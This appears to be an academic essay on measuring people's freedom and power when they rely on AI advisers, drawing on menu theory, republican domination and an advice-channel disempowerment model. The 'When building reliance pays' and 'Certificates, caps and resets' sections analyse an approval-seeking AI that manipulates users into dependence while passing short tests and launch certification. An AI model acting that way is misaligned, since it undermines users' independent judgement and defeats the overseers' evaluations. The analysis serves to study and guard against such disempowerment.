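| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The resident can lose more bits than the firm gains. At ε = 0.1 she has lost 0.29 bits and the firm has gained 0.007. Chance accounts for most of her loss at that stage, because neither her wish nor the advice determines whether she relies on the assistant that day. An audit that measured only the firm's gain could miss her loss.

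The figure of 0.03 bits also depends on the pattern of the firm's recommendations. If the firm always recommends A, a resident who wants A always gets it, and one who wants B gets it a fifth of the time. Her control is then about 0.11 bits, nearly four times as much as under random advice. Yet in both cases, changing her wish changes the probability of going to A by exactly 0.2. Control is higher under the steady bias only because her outcome reveals more about her wish, since anyone who goes to B must have wanted B. The difference in probability, 1 − ε, is therefore the safer measure for comparing a biased assistant with an erratic one.

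Another assumption is that she falls into relying on the assistant without choosing to. If following the advice is one of her strategies, alongside going to A and going to B, her control under random advice at ε = 0.8 is 0.2 bits. On this measure, a person who has decided to delegate has about seven times as much freedom as one who has stopped thinking about it, but both behave identically, so clinic records and chat logs can't distinguish them.

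### Menus

Basteck and Lojkine use menus instead of frequencies. They study mechanisms, procedures in which people state their preferences and a rule turns the statements into an outcome. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she can bring about given what everyone else does. In a mechanism, this means every outcome she could get by changing her own statement while the others' statements stay fixed.

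The same method measures both freedom and power over others. A person's freedom is the menu of outcomes that matter to her, and her power over her neighbours is the menu of outcomes that matter to them. The size of each menu can serve as a numerical measure. In many settings the two sizes are equal, because a person can't change anyone else's outcome without changing her own, or her own without changing someone else's. An agent who can change other people's outcomes while her own stays the same is called "bossy", and can have more power over others than freedom. The firm in the town is an extreme example. At ε = 1 it can send the five residents to the clinics in 32 different combinations, but if it doesn't care who goes where, its menu for itself has only one entry.

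The size of the resident's menu depends on where the mechanism starts. If it starts at the clinics' sign-up sheet, she can always write A or B, so her menu has two entries at every value of ε. If it starts with her wish and includes the assistant, her menu has two entries when she thinks for herself and one when she follows advice, so its average size is 2 − ε, or 1.2 at ε = 0.8. Basteck and Lojkine prove that when a person's preferences are random and independent of other people's, average menu size equals the number of outcomes times the chance of getting her favourite. Her chance at ε = 0.8 is 0.6, which also gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

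The paper's central theorem links freedom to welfare for strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can ever do better by misstating her preferences. One mechanism Pareto-dominates another if it never leaves anyone worse off, whatever people's preferences, and sometimes leaves someone better off. The theorem states that one strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates another exactly when it gives everyone at least as much freedom and someone more. A person has more freedom under one mechanism than another if her menu under the first contains everything on her menu under the second, plus something else.

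One direction is easy to see. A strategy-proof mechanism always gives a person her favourite item on her menu, since otherwise she could get it by lying, so adding items to the menu can't hurt her. For the other direction, suppose a reform removes an item from her menu. Under some preferences that item is her favourite, so the old mechanism gives it to her and the new one can't. The reform then leaves her worse off, so it doesn't Pareto-dominate the old mechanism.

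The argument holds only if every outcome that matters to a person could be her favourite. If she is certain to rank option c last, replacing a rule that always gives her c with one that lets her choose between a and b makes her better off, even though her new menu doesn't contain the old one.

So within this class of mechanisms, a reformer who cares about welfare and one who cares about freedom will agree about which changes benefit everyone. But the theorem doesn't help them with concentrated power, because it identifies waste, and a regime can be extremely unequal without wasting anything. Basteck and Lojkine point out that even dictatorship passes the test, since every alternative takes something from the dictator.

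### Three people and three plots

In the same framework, two things one might want from a fair procedure conflict. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom have to share out three allotment plots, a, b and c. Sam ranks them a, c, b, and Tom ranks them a, b, c.

They could trade using a rule called top trading cycles. Ruth starts as the owner of plot a, Sam of b and Tom of c. Each points to the owner of the plot they want most. When the pointing forms a loop, each person in it takes the plot they wanted and leaves. Anyone who wants their own plot keeps it and leaves too. The rest repeat the process with the remaining plots. Or they could use a serial dictatorship, in which Ruth picks first, Sam picks second and Tom takes what is left.

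| Ruth asks for | Under trading | Under the fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| a | Sam gets c, Tom gets b | Sam gets c, Tom gets b |
| b | Sam gets a, Tom gets c | Sam gets a, Tom gets c |
| c | Sam gets b, Tom gets a | Sam gets a, Tom gets b |

Ruth can have any plot under either rule. Under trading, her choice can also leave Tom with any of the three plots, so she has complete power over him. Under the fixed order, her choice can only move Tom between b and c, and Sam between a and c.

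Tom may still prefer to trade. Under the fixed order he gets what is left regardless of his preferences, so his menu always has just one entry. Under trading, if Ruth and Sam both wanted c most, he could keep c or swap it for either of theirs, so he would have complete freedom.

Basteck and Lojkine prove that the conflict is general. They consider rules that are efficient (no reshuffle could help one person without hurting another) and that no group can exploit by jointly misstating its preferences. With four or more people, top trading cycles are the only such rules that give everyone a chance of complete freedom, and also the only ones under which anybody might have complete power over anybody else. The only such rules that never let one person move another between more than two outcomes are bipolar serial dictatorships. In these, at most two people own everything at the start and may trade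 with each other, and then the rest choose in a fixed order. The simplest case is the fixed order with Ruth at the top.

No rule in this class offers more freedom overall than another, either. If everyone's preferences are random and independent, the average menu for n people has (n + 1)/2 plots, which is two for Ruth, Sam and Tom. When everyone ranks the plots identically, every rule gives one person a menu of all n plots, another a menu of n − 1, and so on down to a person with only one plot and therefore no choice.

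The rules differ in who gets the freedom and for how long. A fixed order looks safer if one checks people two at a time, but it puts Ruth at the top permanently. Trading looks better to anyone worried about entrenched power, because the privileged position belongs to whoever owns what the others want, so it can move when their wants change. Top trading cycles produce the same allocation as a competitive market, and in market terms the people with the largest menus are the richest. Basteck and Lojkine take this as a sign that property can confer power over others even where nobody has a monopoly.

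### Grouping, habits and honest reports

All these figures depend on which outcomes the analyst treats as different. If the bus driver's outcomes all count as the same for him, he has no freedom on Rommeswinkel's measure. Suppose each clinic offers four appointment times, and residents choose freely among them, picking each equally often. At ε = 0 a resident has 3 bits of control over her visit, 1 for the clinic and 2 for the time. At ε = 0.8 she has 2.03 bits, about a third less, although she has lost nearly all her control over which clinic she visits. Rommeswinkel leaves the grouping of outcomes to the policy maker and cites the economist Robert Sugden's argument that every measure of freedom of choice depends on how outcomes are grouped.

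Reliance on observed behaviour is a more serious weakness. If clinic A is better and every resident freely chooses it, mutual information measures their freedom as zero, just as it would if B had closed. Rommeswinkel defends the measure by saying that it captures the freedom that goes with a role, not an individual's freedom, using the variety of what people in that role do. This helps when tastes vary, but not when everyone has the same good reason to choose A.

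Taking the maximum over all the ways a person might behave, as empowerment does, would fix this problem but lose the Montgomery result. A black passenger could in principle refuse half the time, and since refusing reliably led to jail, her maximum would be a full bit, the same as a white passenger's. Fear affects Rommeswinkel's measure only by changing what people do. Behavioural data alone don't show whether people avoid an option out of fear or because they don't want it, so the analyst also needs to know their reasons.

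Menus have a different weakness, which is that they rely on people reporting their preferences honestly. When people gain by misstating their preferences, the outcomes they can bring about are a poor guide to what they can get. Sher (2018), in *Freedom and Voting Power*, finds that in elections with several candidates, the chance that a voter can change the result is only an upper limit on her power. Under some voting rules, ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose, so a voter may be able to change the result without being able to steer it. Basteck and Lojkine's framework also ignores how other people adjust when one person changes course. They say it can't yet handle monopoly power, which is a large gap for anyone studying a dominant AI firm.

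In his earlier paper, Sher instead makes the value judgements explicit. The analyst lists the attributes that matter for freedom and gives each a weight. A menu's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Adding a red car to a menu that already includes a blue one adds almost nothing to the score, because the blue car already has the attribute "travelling by car".

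In one of Sher's examples, the attributes are opposing the government, going unpunished, and doing both at once, each with a weight of 1. A citizen who can either protest and be punished or go for a quiet walk scores 2. A citizen who can protest unpunished scores 3, even if that is the only thing she can do. The measure captures what is wrong with the first citizen's position without needing data on how many people dare to protest, and it would do the same for the Montgomery passengers. But it gives the higher score to someone who has no choice, which Pattanaik and Xu's conditions rule out.

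These scores express the intrinsic value of having access to something. Sher combines them with an instrumental value, which is how well off a person expects to be when she doesn't yet know what she will want. A citizen so loyal that she would never criticise the government loses no instrumental value if it takes away her right to criticise it. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something must give some weight to intrinsic value.

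If being able to reach each clinic has a weight of 1, Sher's intrinsic score falls from 2 at ε = 0 to 1.2 at ε = 0.8 and 1 at ε = 1, where the resident's wish no longer matters. These scores equal the average menu sizes. At ε = 0.8 she has lost 80 per cent of the difference between full control and none by this measure, but 97 per cent when it is measured in bits. The weights can reflect that reaching A matters more to her than reaching B, but somebody has to choose them.

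## Freedom from another party's influence

At ε = 0.8 the resident got the clinic she wanted with probability 0.6, but only because the firm's advice was random. If the firm knew her wishes and always recommended the clinic she wanted, the probability would rise to 1. By the measures of control, she would then have lost nothing to the assistant, since her wish alone would decide where she went. But she could lose most of that control if the firm changed its policy. Political philosophers have long argued over whether someone in her position is free, usually with the example of a slave with a kind master.

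### The kindly master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls the slave unfree because the master could interfere. Interfering, for Pettit, means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time, she still speaks only with his permission.

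Pettit asks only for adequate security in basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and associating with others, not for protection against every such power. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides much of it, but social norms and the threat of ostracism can provide some too.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents it. On their view, a master's unused power limits a slave's freedom only to the extent that the master might use it. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), Carter turns this idea into a quantity called expected preclusion. To calculate it, the analyst lists the combinations of actions open to a person, weights each by the probability that other people would block it if she tried, and adds up the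 results. Carter thinks it would be absurd to call two people equally free when one has a 99 per cent chance of being stopped and the other has a 1 per cent chance.

He counts combinations of actions so that threats reduce a person's measured freedom. When a bandit says "Your money or your life", his victim can keep her money or walk away, but not both.

Pettit has objected that a theory of this kind implies a slave can become freer by grovelling, because grovelling lowers the probability of interference. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen, 2023) reports Kramer's answer, in which a bully called Barry lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has curried favour with him. Grovelling gives Ernest no new freedom, since he could have had the apple on those terms all along, but Barry's power has already removed his option of eating the apple without grovelling. Expected preclusion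 therefore does detect the power of most real masters, who would punish a slave for ceasing to please them.

For the remaining case, the master who would put up with anything, Pettit distinguishes between its being possible *for* an agent to interfere and its being possible *that* some agent might acquire the power to interfere. Both are worrying in proportion to their probability, but in the first case the person is also under somebody's actual power, which is objectionable however unlikely interference is. For example, a firm that could rewrite its assistant's instructions today already has power over its users, while a thief who might one day steal the model does not.

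Pettit uses the same distinction to answer the charge that nobody could be free by his standard. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that citizens need enough power to resist their government, but that this power also lets them dominate any individual among them. Pettit replies that people who might gang up on someone don't yet dominate her. Hostile customers in a café dominate a visitor only if each knows that the others would back him up. This seems a fair answer, but it makes domination hard to measure from outside, because the analyst has to find out what the customers know about each other.

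### Worst case or expected value

Suppose the master stays kind with probability 0.99, and the slave always gets his way if the master stays kind and never gets it if he doesn't. The slave's expected chance of getting his way is 0.99, and his worst-case chance is 0. If the probability that the master stays kind rises to 0.999999, the expected chance rises to 0.999999 too, but the worst case stays at 0. Formally, the philosophers disagree about whether to average over the policies a powerful party might adopt or to take the worst of them.

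The choice may matter little for ordinary politics. Moen argues that reliably enforced rights, which let people look one another in the eye, also reduce the probability that others will prevent them from acting. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that the two camps might reach the same judgements because they describe the same thing, or because they describe different things that tend to occur together. With AI assistants, one could easily occur without the other, because a careful firm with a popular assistant may have a great deal of power to mislead people but very little inclination to do so.

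Calculating an expected value requires a probability for the firm's future conduct, which the firm itself decides. Ten years of good advice show how people fare under one policy but provide little evidence of how they would fare under another. Calculating a worst case doesn't require an estimate of the firm's motives, but it does require a list of what the firm could do, and the result can depend heavily on which actions are included.

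### A working definition

A person is free from an actor's influence to the degree that no policy of the actor could change the distribution of the person's outcomes. If P_σ is that distribution when the actor follows policy σ, then

freedom from influence = 1 − max over σ, σ′ of TV(P_σ, P_σ′),

where TV is again total variation distance. The measure is 1 if nothing the actor could do would matter to the person's outcomes, and 0 if the actor can settle them completely. At ε = 0.8 the firm can change the probability that a resident goes to clinic A by 0.8, so her freedom from its influence is 0.2.

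The definition has several precursors. The idea that unused power counts comes from Pettit. In Basteck and Lojkine's menu framework, a person is wholly free from another's influence when the other's menu for him has only one entry. In the theory of voting, *The Player's Effect* (2008) defines a player's effect as how far a change in that player's signal alone can move the expected result. The paper reserves the word "influence" for the chance of casting the deciding vote, a notion it credits to Ben-Or and Linial.

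Freedom from influence is broader than freedom from domination. An honest argument that changes someone's mind is influence, but it isn't interference in Pettit's sense. He also holds that an agent unaware of its power to interfere doesn't really have that power, whereas a firm can influence people without knowing it. Freedom from influence doesn't guarantee control, since a castaway on an empty island is free from other people's influence but can do very little.

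Complete freedom from influence isn't a sensible goal for shared decisions. Basteck and Lojkine point out that a voter can affect her own outcome only by changing the result for everyone. Any control she has over the vote therefore reduces the others' freedom from her influence.

*Digital Domination* gives an example of influence without interference. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. The advertising system has changed his behaviour before showing him any advertisements. The article proposes giving people ways to hold such systems, and the companies behind them, to account.

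Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument the article discusses, think that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and aren't made harsher by hunger. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm may simply transmit its creators' will unless customers can challenge its decisions. The definition above doesn't depend on whether an algorithm has a will, since it is enough that somebody could change what the algorithm does.

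### When reliance grows

So far, the reliance rate in the town has been fixed. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies what happens when the adviser can change it. He disputes the view that an AI that can only give advice is safe because people can always ignore it. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way by herself.

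The first of the model's two equations describes behaviour:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ).

Here xₜ is the person's situation in round t, and "~" means "is drawn from". With probability 1 − εₜ she does what she would have done anyway, and her next situation is drawn from T₀. With probability εₜ she does what the adviser's message mₜ directs, and her next situation is drawn from D.

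The second equation describes reliance:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Reliance fades at rate δ and grows with each message by η(1 − εₜ), where η is high for an engaging or flattering message. The factor 1 − εₜ shrinks as reliance grows, so each message with the same η adds less than the one before. If η = 0.1 and nothing fades, reliance goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. If δ = 0.05 and the adviser keeps sending messages with η = 0.1, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

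A message can build a person's reliance even when it recommends exactly what they were already going to do. An auditor who checks each recommendation for harm would find nothing wrong with such a message.

### What a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value she can secure whatever the adviser says:

W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(π, σ).

She picks her policy π, and the adviser picks the messages σ that are worst for her. V_u is the total value of what follows when u describes her wants, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before. Her power is the collection of values she can guarantee herself, one for every set of wants she might have. The formula takes the minimum in order to match Pettit's standard. It holds ε fixed, so it describes her position at one level of reliance.

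The adviser's power is the largest total variation distance it can create between the distribution of the person's situations and actions over time and what that distribution would be without the adviser. In a single round, this distance can't exceed ε. The two definitions differ because an adviser's ability to wreck someone's plans counts as power, while the person wants to know what she can still achieve.

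In the town, let a resident's outcome be worth 1 if she gets the clinic she wants and 0 if she doesn't. At ε = 0.8, she acts on her own wish a fifth of the time. A well-meaning adviser who knows her wish always recommends that clinic, so she gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. With a random adviser, the probability is 0.6, as before. A hostile adviser always recommends the other clinic, which reduces it to 0.2. Her guarantee is therefore 0.2, whichever adviser she has.

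The hostile adviser can lower her chance of getting the clinic she wants only if it knows which one that is. If it doesn't know, and she is equally likely to want either, her average chance stays at 0.6 whatever it recommends. So by collecting personal data, a firm can cut the chance she can count on from 0.6 to 0.2, even if she relies on its advice just as much as before.

More reliance never raises a guarantee if what Oberman calls the echo condition holds. This means that whatever the person might do by herself, the adviser has some message, or random mixture of messages, that would lead her to do the same thing with the same results. "Carry on as you were" is such a message. If one resident is at ε = 0.5 and another is at ε = 0.8, the second resident's adviser could use 0.3 of its 0.8 to echo whatever she was going to do anyway, which would leave her as well placed as the first. An adviser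 can therefore do anything to the second resident that it can do to the first, so the second can't have a better worst case.

The condition fails, for example, if an adviser wants the person to do A but can say only "do B", because her reliance on its advice then works against the adviser. A language model can produce almost any message, so the condition is probably realistic for chatbots.

Oberman also proves that a person loses at most ε/(1 − γ)² compared with what she could achieve alone. The most anyone can achieve in total is 1/(1 − γ), so this limit is informative only when ε is smaller than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the maximum total is 10, and a reliance rate of ε = 0.05 could reduce a person's total by up to 5, half the maximum. The loss can be this large because small diversions add up and each can reduce what she achieves in later rounds. At ε = 0.8, the limit is 80, eight times the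 maximum total.

### The disempowerment index

A guarantee leaves out both how the adviser actually behaves and the damage it has already done. The model's disempowerment index starts from what the person could have achieved alone at the beginning and subtracts what she can now expect from the adviser she has. It has three parts:

disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit.

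Displacement is how much worse her situation has become, judged by what she could achieve in it alone. The lost guarantee is the further gap between that and what she can secure with the adviser in place. The credit is the amount by which the actual adviser beats the worst one. For a single choice of clinic at ε = 0.8, displacement is zero and the rest is as follows:

| Adviser | Chance of the wished-for clinic | Lost guarantee | Benevolence credit | Disempowerment |
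|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Random | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hostile | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Displacement would be positive if bad advice had lasting effects, for example if a resident had given up a place at clinic B that she couldn't get back.

Pettit would object to the lost guarantee, whose column is the same for all three advisers. Carter and Kramer would care about the resident's chances, weighted by how likely each adviser is. If the firm is well-meaning with probability 0.9 and hostile with probability 0.1, her expected chance is 0.92. An audit should report both the lost guarantee and the expected chance, because a disempowerment score of 0 could mean that she relies on nobody or that she relies heavily on somebody kind.

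### When building reliance pays

All of this can happen even if the adviser does not seek power. Oberman assumes its only reward is the user's approval in each round. It can send the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the user rely on it more but lowers approval by c. Users who already rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so approval rises by α for each unit of reliance.

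From a start of no reliance, one dependence-building message costs c now and adds η to reliance in the next round, after which the addition fades at rate δ. The later approval is worth αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) today. This exceeds the cost when the adviser is patient enough, meaning that γ is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no fading, γ* is 0.5. An adviser with γ = 0.45 never builds reliance. One with γ = 0.55 sends two dependence-building messages, which raise reliance to 0.19. It then stops because reliance has less room to grow, so another message would gain the adviser less than it gives up. More patient advisers stop at higher levels of reliance, about 0.89 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99, where the user has almost no independence left.

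In the paper's main example, messages build reliance more slowly, with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, and reliance returns to zero after every session. In a session of fifteen rounds, a dependence-building message in the first round brings extra approval in the other fourteen, worth 0.097 in total. That is less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending it, so the adviser never sends one. In a session of sixteen rounds, the same message brings extra approval worth 0.102, so the adviser sends it.

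The sixteenth round matters less than this sharp switch suggests. Only one dependence-building message is worth sending in a session of that length, and it raises reliance to just 0.01. If reliance never reset, the same adviser would send 64 such messages and raise reliance to 0.47. A developer who tested the assistant only in short sessions could therefore see good behaviour, then release it with the same rewards for use in relationships long enough to make dependence worth building. These results describe an adviser that plans optimally, which a real chatbot may not do. Judging how close a given product is to the threshold would also require estimates of α, c and η.

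### Certificates, caps and resets

A regulator might certify an assistant once, at launch, after checking that users rely on it very little. In the model, the certificate also requires that no message shift the user's behaviour by more than the current reliance rate. This requirement has no effect, because the first equation already makes a larger shift impossible. Reliance can grow after the inspection without breaking any rule. For any starting level of reliance below 1 and any loss short of total, Oberman constructs a case in which a sufficiently patient adviser passes every check and still causes a loss larger than the one specified.

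A cap does more because it holds ε below a level that nothing in the conversation can change, which limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose. One way to impose a cap would be to withhold recommendations on a fixed share of decisions. But the adviser may still gain by building reliance up to the cap, and even a low cap can't undo lasting harm. Suppose an adviser can steer the person into a bad situation with no way out, and a cap holds reliance at 0.01. Her chance of having avoided that situation is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500.

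A reset returns reliance to its starting level at regular intervals. If sessions are short enough, the adviser has no reason to build dependence, because it won't have time to gain back what it gives up to do so. But the reset doesn't limit influence within a session. If a user starts with a reliance rate of 0.5, and each message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, the rate reaches 0.81 by the tenth round.

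Resets are also difficult in practice because reliance is a habit of the user. If a firm deletes the assistant's memory of a conversation, the user will still be in the habit of not checking its answers. Deleting the memory reduces her reliance only to the extent that she trusted the assistant because it remembered her.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman does not account for changes in what people want, leaving them to future work. If the assistant persuades a resident to prefer clinic A, she will go there on her own initiative, and ε will not reflect the change in her preference.

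The model also leaves out people who use advice as information. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. In the model, she can only obey or act as if she had heard nothing. A person who could also learn from the messages could guarantee at least as much, so the model overstates her loss. It is an open question whether her guarantee would still fall steadily as reliance grew.

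In the model, flattery and disuse affect how much a resident relies on the assistant, but the quality of the advice does not. In practice, a resident would presumably stop listening to an assistant that kept sending them to the wrong clinic. That makes permanent sabotage at ε = 0.8 implausible, but it doesn't rule out years of good advice followed by bad advice on one important occasion.

Two more simplifications make the model's results too optimistic. The model assumes that people remain as competent without the adviser as they were at the start, but unused skills fade, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore them. It also gives each person a single reliance rate, although someone might follow an assistant on every medical question and ignore it on politics.

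### Relying on doctors

If patients considered only their guaranteed chance of recovery, they would all avoid doctors. Suppose a patient recovers half the time when she treats herself, 90 per cent of the time with a good doctor's treatment, and 10 per cent of the time with a malicious doctor's. If she follows medical advice with probability 0.8 and otherwise treats herself, her chance of recovery is 0.82 with the good doctor and 0.18 with the malicious one. Seeing a doctor therefore lowers her guaranteed chance from 0.5 to 0.18. Judged by her expected chance of recovery, she should still go unless the doctor is more likely than not to be malicious.

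The guarantee is better understood as one drawback of relying on someone, which the benefits can outweigh. In this example, the good doctor's disempowerment index is −0.32, which means the patient is better off with the doctor than alone.

The worst case should also include only what the doctor could do given the checks on him. In Pettit's example of harmless interference, which Moen discusses, a man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him a drink that evening, she is following his instructions. A patient has less control over her doctor, but she can leave, sue or ask for a second opinion. If a second opinion caught 90 per cent of malicious treatment and replaced it with good care, her guarantee would rise from 0.18 to about 0.76, well above the 0.5 she could achieve alone.

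Under a worst-case measure, then, useful dependence is objectionable only when it lacks reliable checks. But a check's reliability is a probability, so assessing it brings back the expected values that Pettit wanted to avoid. Moen similarly observes that law protects people only while officials choose to enforce it and social norms hold them to doing so. An analyst has to decide which checks to treat as fixed, and should state that choice.

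Checks also depend on people's ability to judge the adviser. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already had reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can assess its track record, as patients can to some extent with doctors. Rost argues that this account fails when the authority is so much more capable than the people under it that they can't evaluate its performance. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

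Another difference between doctors and a dominant AI firm is that there are many doctors. Suppose each of the town's five residents has her own doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. The chance that all five residents have a hostile adviser is then one in ten billion. If one firm with the same 1 per cent chance of being hostile advises everybody, that chance is one in a hundred. Each resident's expected outcome and guarantee are the same in both towns, because these figures are calculated one person at a time and don't reflect the difference in this shared risk.

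## Equality of power across people

At a reliance rate of 0.8, the analyst's choice of whom to count determines whether the town advised by one firm is less equal than the town with five independent doctors.

### Who counts, and equality of what

If only the residents count, influence is perfectly equal within each town. If their advisers count too, the doctors' town has five residents who each have an influence of 0.2 over one choice of clinic, and five doctors who each have 0.8. In the other town, the firm has an influence of 0.8 over each of the five choices, or four-fifths of all the influence over clinics.

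Deciding whether an AI system should count as a separate actor is harder. As long as the firm can rewrite the assistant's instructions, the assistant's influence belongs to the firm, and counting both would count the same influence twice. If nobody could control the assistant any longer, an analyst who left it out would miss four-fifths of the influence in town. Five copies of one assistant, each advising one resident, look the same in the data as five doctors, but the firm can change all the copies with one edit. Copies that follow the same policy should therefore count as one actor.

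The analyst must also decide whether to compare people's freedom, their power over others, or both. Suppose a mayor picks everyone's clinic, including her own, and settles every town matter alone. Under one possible test, an arrangement passes if no change could make anyone freer without loss to someone else. The mayor's control of the clinics fails if only freedom counts, because she could let her neighbours choose for themselves and still choose her own clinic. It passes if losing power over others also counts as a loss. Her control of town matters passes either way, because giving a neighbour any say would reduce her freedom: in at least one case, his vote would decide the result and could defeat hers. Majority rule also passes, so a dictatorship and a democracy can both pass this test.

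### Gini and the effective number of actors

The usual measures of equality come from economics. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between people's scores, divided by twice the average score:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄),

where xᵢ is person i's score, n is the number of people and x̄ is the average. It is 0 when everyone is equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. The effective number of actors is one divided by the sum of squared shares, which makes it the inverse of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. In the firm's town, five residents have shares of 0.04 and the firm has 0.8, so there are effectively 1.5 actors and the Gini coefficient is 0.63. In the doctors' town, there are effectively 7.4 actors and the Gini coefficient is 0.3.

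Both measures satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires that a transfer from a stronger person to a weaker one reduce inequality, as long as the two don't swap places. What counts as a transfer of power depends on whether the analyst counts options or bits. Suppose one person has eight options (3 bits) and another has two (1 bit). Moving three options leaves each with five. Moving one bit leaves each with 2 bits, or four options, so the total falls from ten options to eight. The choice of unit also changes how unequal the same people appear. If one person has a single option and another has two, the second has all the power when the analyst counts bits, and the effective number of actors is 1. When the analyst counts options, the second has two-thirds of the power, and the effective number is 1.8.

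A more serious problem is that these measures use only shares. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that the group would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has complete control over the order. If they all turned stubborn, each would lose most of that control, but their shares would still be equal and neither measure would change. Likewise, the town's residents lose control as they rely more on the assistant, but their shares stay equal and the measures don't change.

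Share-based measures can improve when people lose power. If one person has 3 bits of power and another has 1, taking 2 bits from the first produces perfect equality. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake. An analyst can guard against it by reporting average power alongside the equality measure, or by using a score that falls whenever anyone loses power.

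### From possible goals to one person's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham constructed such a score as an objective for AI systems in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). They doubt that an AI can reliably learn what people want, so they start from all the goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as those in which a resident is a patient at clinic A.

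For each goal g, the person has a capability C between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the goal is already met and 0 if everything ends without it. Otherwise,

C(now) = γ × the average of C over possible next states,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore the chance of reaching the goal, marked down for delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has C = 0.73. The probabilities come from a model of how the person would behave if she had that goal, including her mistakes. They also reflect what the AI will do and what other people might do, averaged over those people's possible goals.

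This formula is based on six axioms, but they don't fully determine it. They require, for instance, that C depend only on the probabilities of what happens, and that it be 0 exactly when the goal can't be reached. Many other ways of transforming and averaging the probabilities would also satisfy them. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest and call this a pragmatic choice.

A person's power adds up her capabilities over all her possible goals:

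I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

If she can be sure of reaching any one of k goals, her power is log₂ k bits. Here the axioms do determine the formula, except for the value of ζ:

- **The sum.** If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it must not affect which of them gives the person more power. Goals she can't reach must add nothing.
- **The exponent.** If a delay lowers all capabilities by the same factor, the ranking of situations must stay the same. Only a power function guarantees this.
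- **ζ above 1.** Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.
- **The logarithm.** Power over unrelated matters must add up. Two clinics and four appointment times give eight combinations, and 3 bits is the sum of 1 and 2.

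Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person with complete control over k outcomes scores log₂ k, and a person whose outcomes are left entirely to chance scores −log₂ k. If the only goals are the two clinics, a resident who receives random advice scores 1 bit at ε = 0 and −1 bit at ε = 1. At ε = 0.8, she reaches whichever clinic she wants with probability 0.6, so her score is log₂(2 × 0.6²) ≈ −0.47 bits.

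### Giving most weight to the weakest

The next formula combines everyone's power into one score:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the score favours the weak. At ξ = 1, each person adds one divided by her number of options to the sum. Someone with two options adds 1/2 and someone with a thousand adds 1/1,000, so the sum consists mostly of the weakest people's contributions. A smaller sum means a higher score.

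Several axioms carry over from the previous step. Everyone counts alike, more power for anyone raises the score, and a person whose power is the same in two situations doesn't affect how those situations rank. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged, so a person's contribution must shrink to zero as her power grows. The exponential then follows from the axiom about delays and either the Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to bits, or an axiom that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power. The outer logarithm makes power over unrelated matters add up when there is only one person, but such power can't add up in general when there are several.

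| Two people's power, in bits | Gini coefficient | Effective number | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 0.997 |
| Unlimited and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unlike the share-based measures, P distinguishes two people with 2 bits each from two people with 1 bit each. In the town with random advice, P falls from −1.3 at ε = 0 to −2.8 at ε = 0.8, while the effective number of residents doesn't change.

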